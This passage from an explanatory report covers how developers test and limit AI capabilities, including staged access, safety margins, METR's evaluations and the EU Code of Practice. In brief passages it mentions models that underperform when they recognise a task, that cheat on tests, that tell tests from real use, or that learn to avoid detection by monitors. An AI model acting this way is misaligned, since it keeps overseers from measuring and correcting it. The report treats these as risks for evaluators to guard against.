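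**Staged access.** A developer can release a model to a few trusted customers first and to everyone else later. The trusted customers get the whole capability, so the protection depends on choosing them well and on how well they secure their accounts. Everyone else has to wait, which gives the developer time to fix faults and prepare safeguards. However, a small group will also discover less. In the earlier example, 100,000 users had an 86% chance of finding the capability in the first month, whereas 1,000 customers would have only a 2% chance. A trial period without surprises is therefore weak evidence that the wider release will have none.

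**Retraining.** Only retraining changes the weights, so only it could remove the ability itself. But it may just teach the model to perform badly when it recognises the task, and a tester who sees the model fail can't easily tell which has happened. Retraining can also damage related skills. For example, a model that can no longer infer a salary from a total and a percentage may have trouble checking a discount on an invoice. The retrained model needs new tests, because the old results describe the previous version.

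All four measures depend on someone controlling access to the model. When a developer publishes weights for download, other people can run copies on their own computers, without the developer's permissions or filters, and can often train away refusals. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't delete the old copies or make people switch. Because it can't withdraw the model if a user discovers a dangerous ability a year later, the case for thorough testing before release is much stronger than for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

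### Reporting the setup and budget

Users can't tell whether they have found something new unless testers publish what they tried. No test can establish that an agent can't divide restaurant bills, but a tester could report that it divided none of 300 bills correctly, and give the date, setup and budget. Readers could then treat the result as a lower bound on the agent's ability and see which setups remain untried.

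Academic papers rarely give this much detail. *Frontier Lag* covers 18,574 papers, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested named language models on work such as medicine, law and programming. It obtained readable full texts for 4,766 of them and checked those for the settings a reader would need.

| Detail | Share of papers that report it, where it applies |
|---|---|
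| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether its reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| When the test took place | 18.4% |
| Whether it had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

The last figure represents 36 of the 3,052 papers for which the authors could judge every setting. That share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3% for those from early 2026. Reporting also varied by field, with 28% of the medical papers giving the date of the test, compared with 5% of the programming papers.

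The audit used a language model to read the papers and had full texts for only about a quarter of them, so its percentages are approximate. But the errors would have to be enormous to turn 1% into a majority. A missing detail doesn't mean that the researchers used a weak setup. In many of the papers that never mention tools, the researchers probably used none and saw no reason to say so. But without that detail, a reader can't tell whether a low score means the model lacked the ability or only a tool such as a calculator.

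Readers can easily take such results too broadly. *Frontier Lag* estimates that about half of the papers' abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models they tested. Those models were often well behind the best available. On an index of model capability from the research group Epoch AI, the median gap was 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. For most papers, that estimate assumes that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the papers that gave a testing date, the median gap was a third as large.

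A lag of this kind is not an overhang, because the newer model has different weights. The audit's illustration mixes lag with overhang. It starts from a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applies nine reductions for factors such as older models, missing tools and weaker scaffolds, ending at 9.9%. Only three of the reductions come from direct measurements, and all three also involve a change of model. The example shows how omissions could add up, but it can't be used to estimate the elicitation gap.

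To improve reporting, the audit proposes a 13-item checklist for authors and suggests that journals and funders require it. Completing it takes little time if researchers record their settings as they work.

### Adding a safety margin

If a test result is a lower bound, a cautious decision needs to allow for what the test missed. METR did this when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model whose time horizon it estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes.

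METR first looked for reasons the estimate might be too low. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It tried two other scaffolds, which did worse than its own. It read the records of failed runs and found seven tasks with problems such as ambiguous instructions. Removing those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting cheating as success gave 3 hours 50 minutes. METR also asked OpenAI whether it knew of any technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. OpenAI replied that it had shared any such technique, but METR could not verify this.

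METR then projected the result six months ahead. It combined many plausible values for the current time horizon with many plausible growth rates, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had used similar models internally before release. For April 2026, 97.5% of the projections were below 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured value. METR judged that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for the dangers it was studying, such as an agent that keeps itself running without human help.

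The later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol give a rough check on that margin. METR's usual scoring put the June model at 11.3 hours, within the projection, but the other two scoring methods put it far outside the projection. METR had also revised its set of tasks in the meantime. The margin may have been large enough, but the evidence is too uncertain to tell.

METR's projection mainly allows for new models, but a margin for overhang has to allow for better setups around the same weights. The expenses company could set such a margin for salaries. Suppose it would give the agent the budget spreadsheet only if the agent works out salaries in fewer than 20% of attempts, and its tests show 10%. Starace found gaps of up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds. Adding 28 points to the test result gives 38%, so the company would withhold the spreadsheet.

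Borrowing a margin from another benchmark is crude because gaps vary widely between tasks. A better method is to have a second team continue the search and see how much the result improves. If one week of work raises the success rate from 4% to 10% and three more weeks raise it only to 12%, a margin of a few points is defensible. If the rate is still rising quickly, the company should keep searching or assume the worst. Large margins also have a drawback, since the company would be withholding the spreadsheet from an agent that may never reveal a salary.

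### Retesting, monitoring and open-ended tasks

A margin that suits one setup may be too small after the company adds a tool. If the expenses agent has four tools and gains a fifth, there are four new pairs and six new sets of three, and it makes sense to test these first. The company should also repeat a sample of its old tests, because the model reads the new tool's description, which may affect how it uses the other tools.

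An agent also needs retesting when its model changes. Vishwarupe and colleagues compared three leading models in four scaffolds. Two people scored 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold had produced them. One scaffold included instructions for the model to help users check its answers, for instance by pointing out its assumptions. This scaffold raised one model to the top score for helping users check answers but made no measurable difference to another. A company that replaces its model therefore can't assume that an old scaffold will have the same effect on the new one, whether it added the scaffold to improve the agent or to restrain it.

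Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release tests have also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. An ability that doesn't show up in a test may still appear in ordinary work, so someone has to watch for it there.

The expenses company could sort a sample of each month's requests by type and test any type that is new. If a dozen employees have started to compare contracts, the company should find out how well the agent does this before more people rely on it. It could also record which tools and files the agent combines, and have a person review each new combination. Such a review might have caught the calculation of Marta's salary, but it would also produce many false alarms, and staff may reasonably object to the company reading their questions. People misusing the agent will try to make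 their requests look ordinary. Developers of downloadable models can't monitor use when the models run on other people's computers.

Monitoring can also be falsely reassuring. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad tendencies were easy to see and that OpenAI had found incidents by monitoring internal use. If a later model showed far fewer bad tendencies, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether the model had improved or was hiding its behavior would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't usually have.

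Testers can also look for unknown abilities before release by setting open-ended tasks. Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discuss this approach in *Open-world evaluations*. The expenses company might give the agent a copy of last year's accounts and three days to find as much wasted money as it can. A person would then read the whole record, including the unsuccessful attempts. The agent might compare invoices with contracts, even if nobody had listed that as an ability to test.

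Such a test is slow and hard to score, and one or two long runs are weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. It may also show that an agent is less capable than its scores suggest. METR notes that agents which could solve many hour-long programming tasks also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Open-ended tasks are most useful for finding what to test next, which a tester can then measure with ordinary repeated tests.

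### What the EU Code requires

The European Union has made part of this advice a formal commitment in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. It would not normally apply to the expenses company, but it might apply to the developer of the company's model.

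Developers who sign the Code must test their models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, according to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Their methods must minimise the risk of drawing out less than the model can do and the risk that the model deceives the testers. The elicitation must also match what people who might misuse the model could manage and how the developer expects customers to use it. Methods include changing the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing allowed for each answer, and training the model further.

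The chapter (European Commission, 2025) defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model so that testers can measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". This is close to reachable capability. The chapter also defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so the standard rises as techniques improve, and a scaffold that was good enough for last year's tests may not be enough now.

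The requirement should reduce the elicitation gap on dangerous tasks that testers have in mind. It helps less with tasks nobody has thought of, because "expected use" depends on what the developer expects. It is also not meant to uncover harmless abilities, such as comparing invoices with contracts, because the chapter deals with large-scale risks to health, safety, security and rights.

The chapter also describes one class of attacker as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. That description concerns hostile operations such as stealing a model's weights, but a developer could describe its elicitation effort in the same terms. For example, "five engineers spent six weeks and €200,000" is far more informative than "state of the art".

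Signatories must keep a detailed description of their tests and results for at least ten years and show it to the EU's AI Office on request. The public gets only summaries, and only when they are needed to assess or reduce risk, so outside researchers may still be unable to see which setups a developer tried.

The Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the law in other ways, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says signatories can withdraw at any time. The law itself is binding, and from 2 August 2026 the Commission has the power to enforce it, including by demanding information and recalling models. A recall can take a model off the market but can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

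After release, signatories have to track serious incidents, using sources such as news reports, social media and research papers, and make it easy for users to report them. They must send a first report to the AI Office within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. These deadlines apply only once there is harm, or good reason to suspect that the model contributed to it. If a user discovered a dangerous ability and did nothing with it, no deadline would apply, even though that is the best time for the developer to find out.
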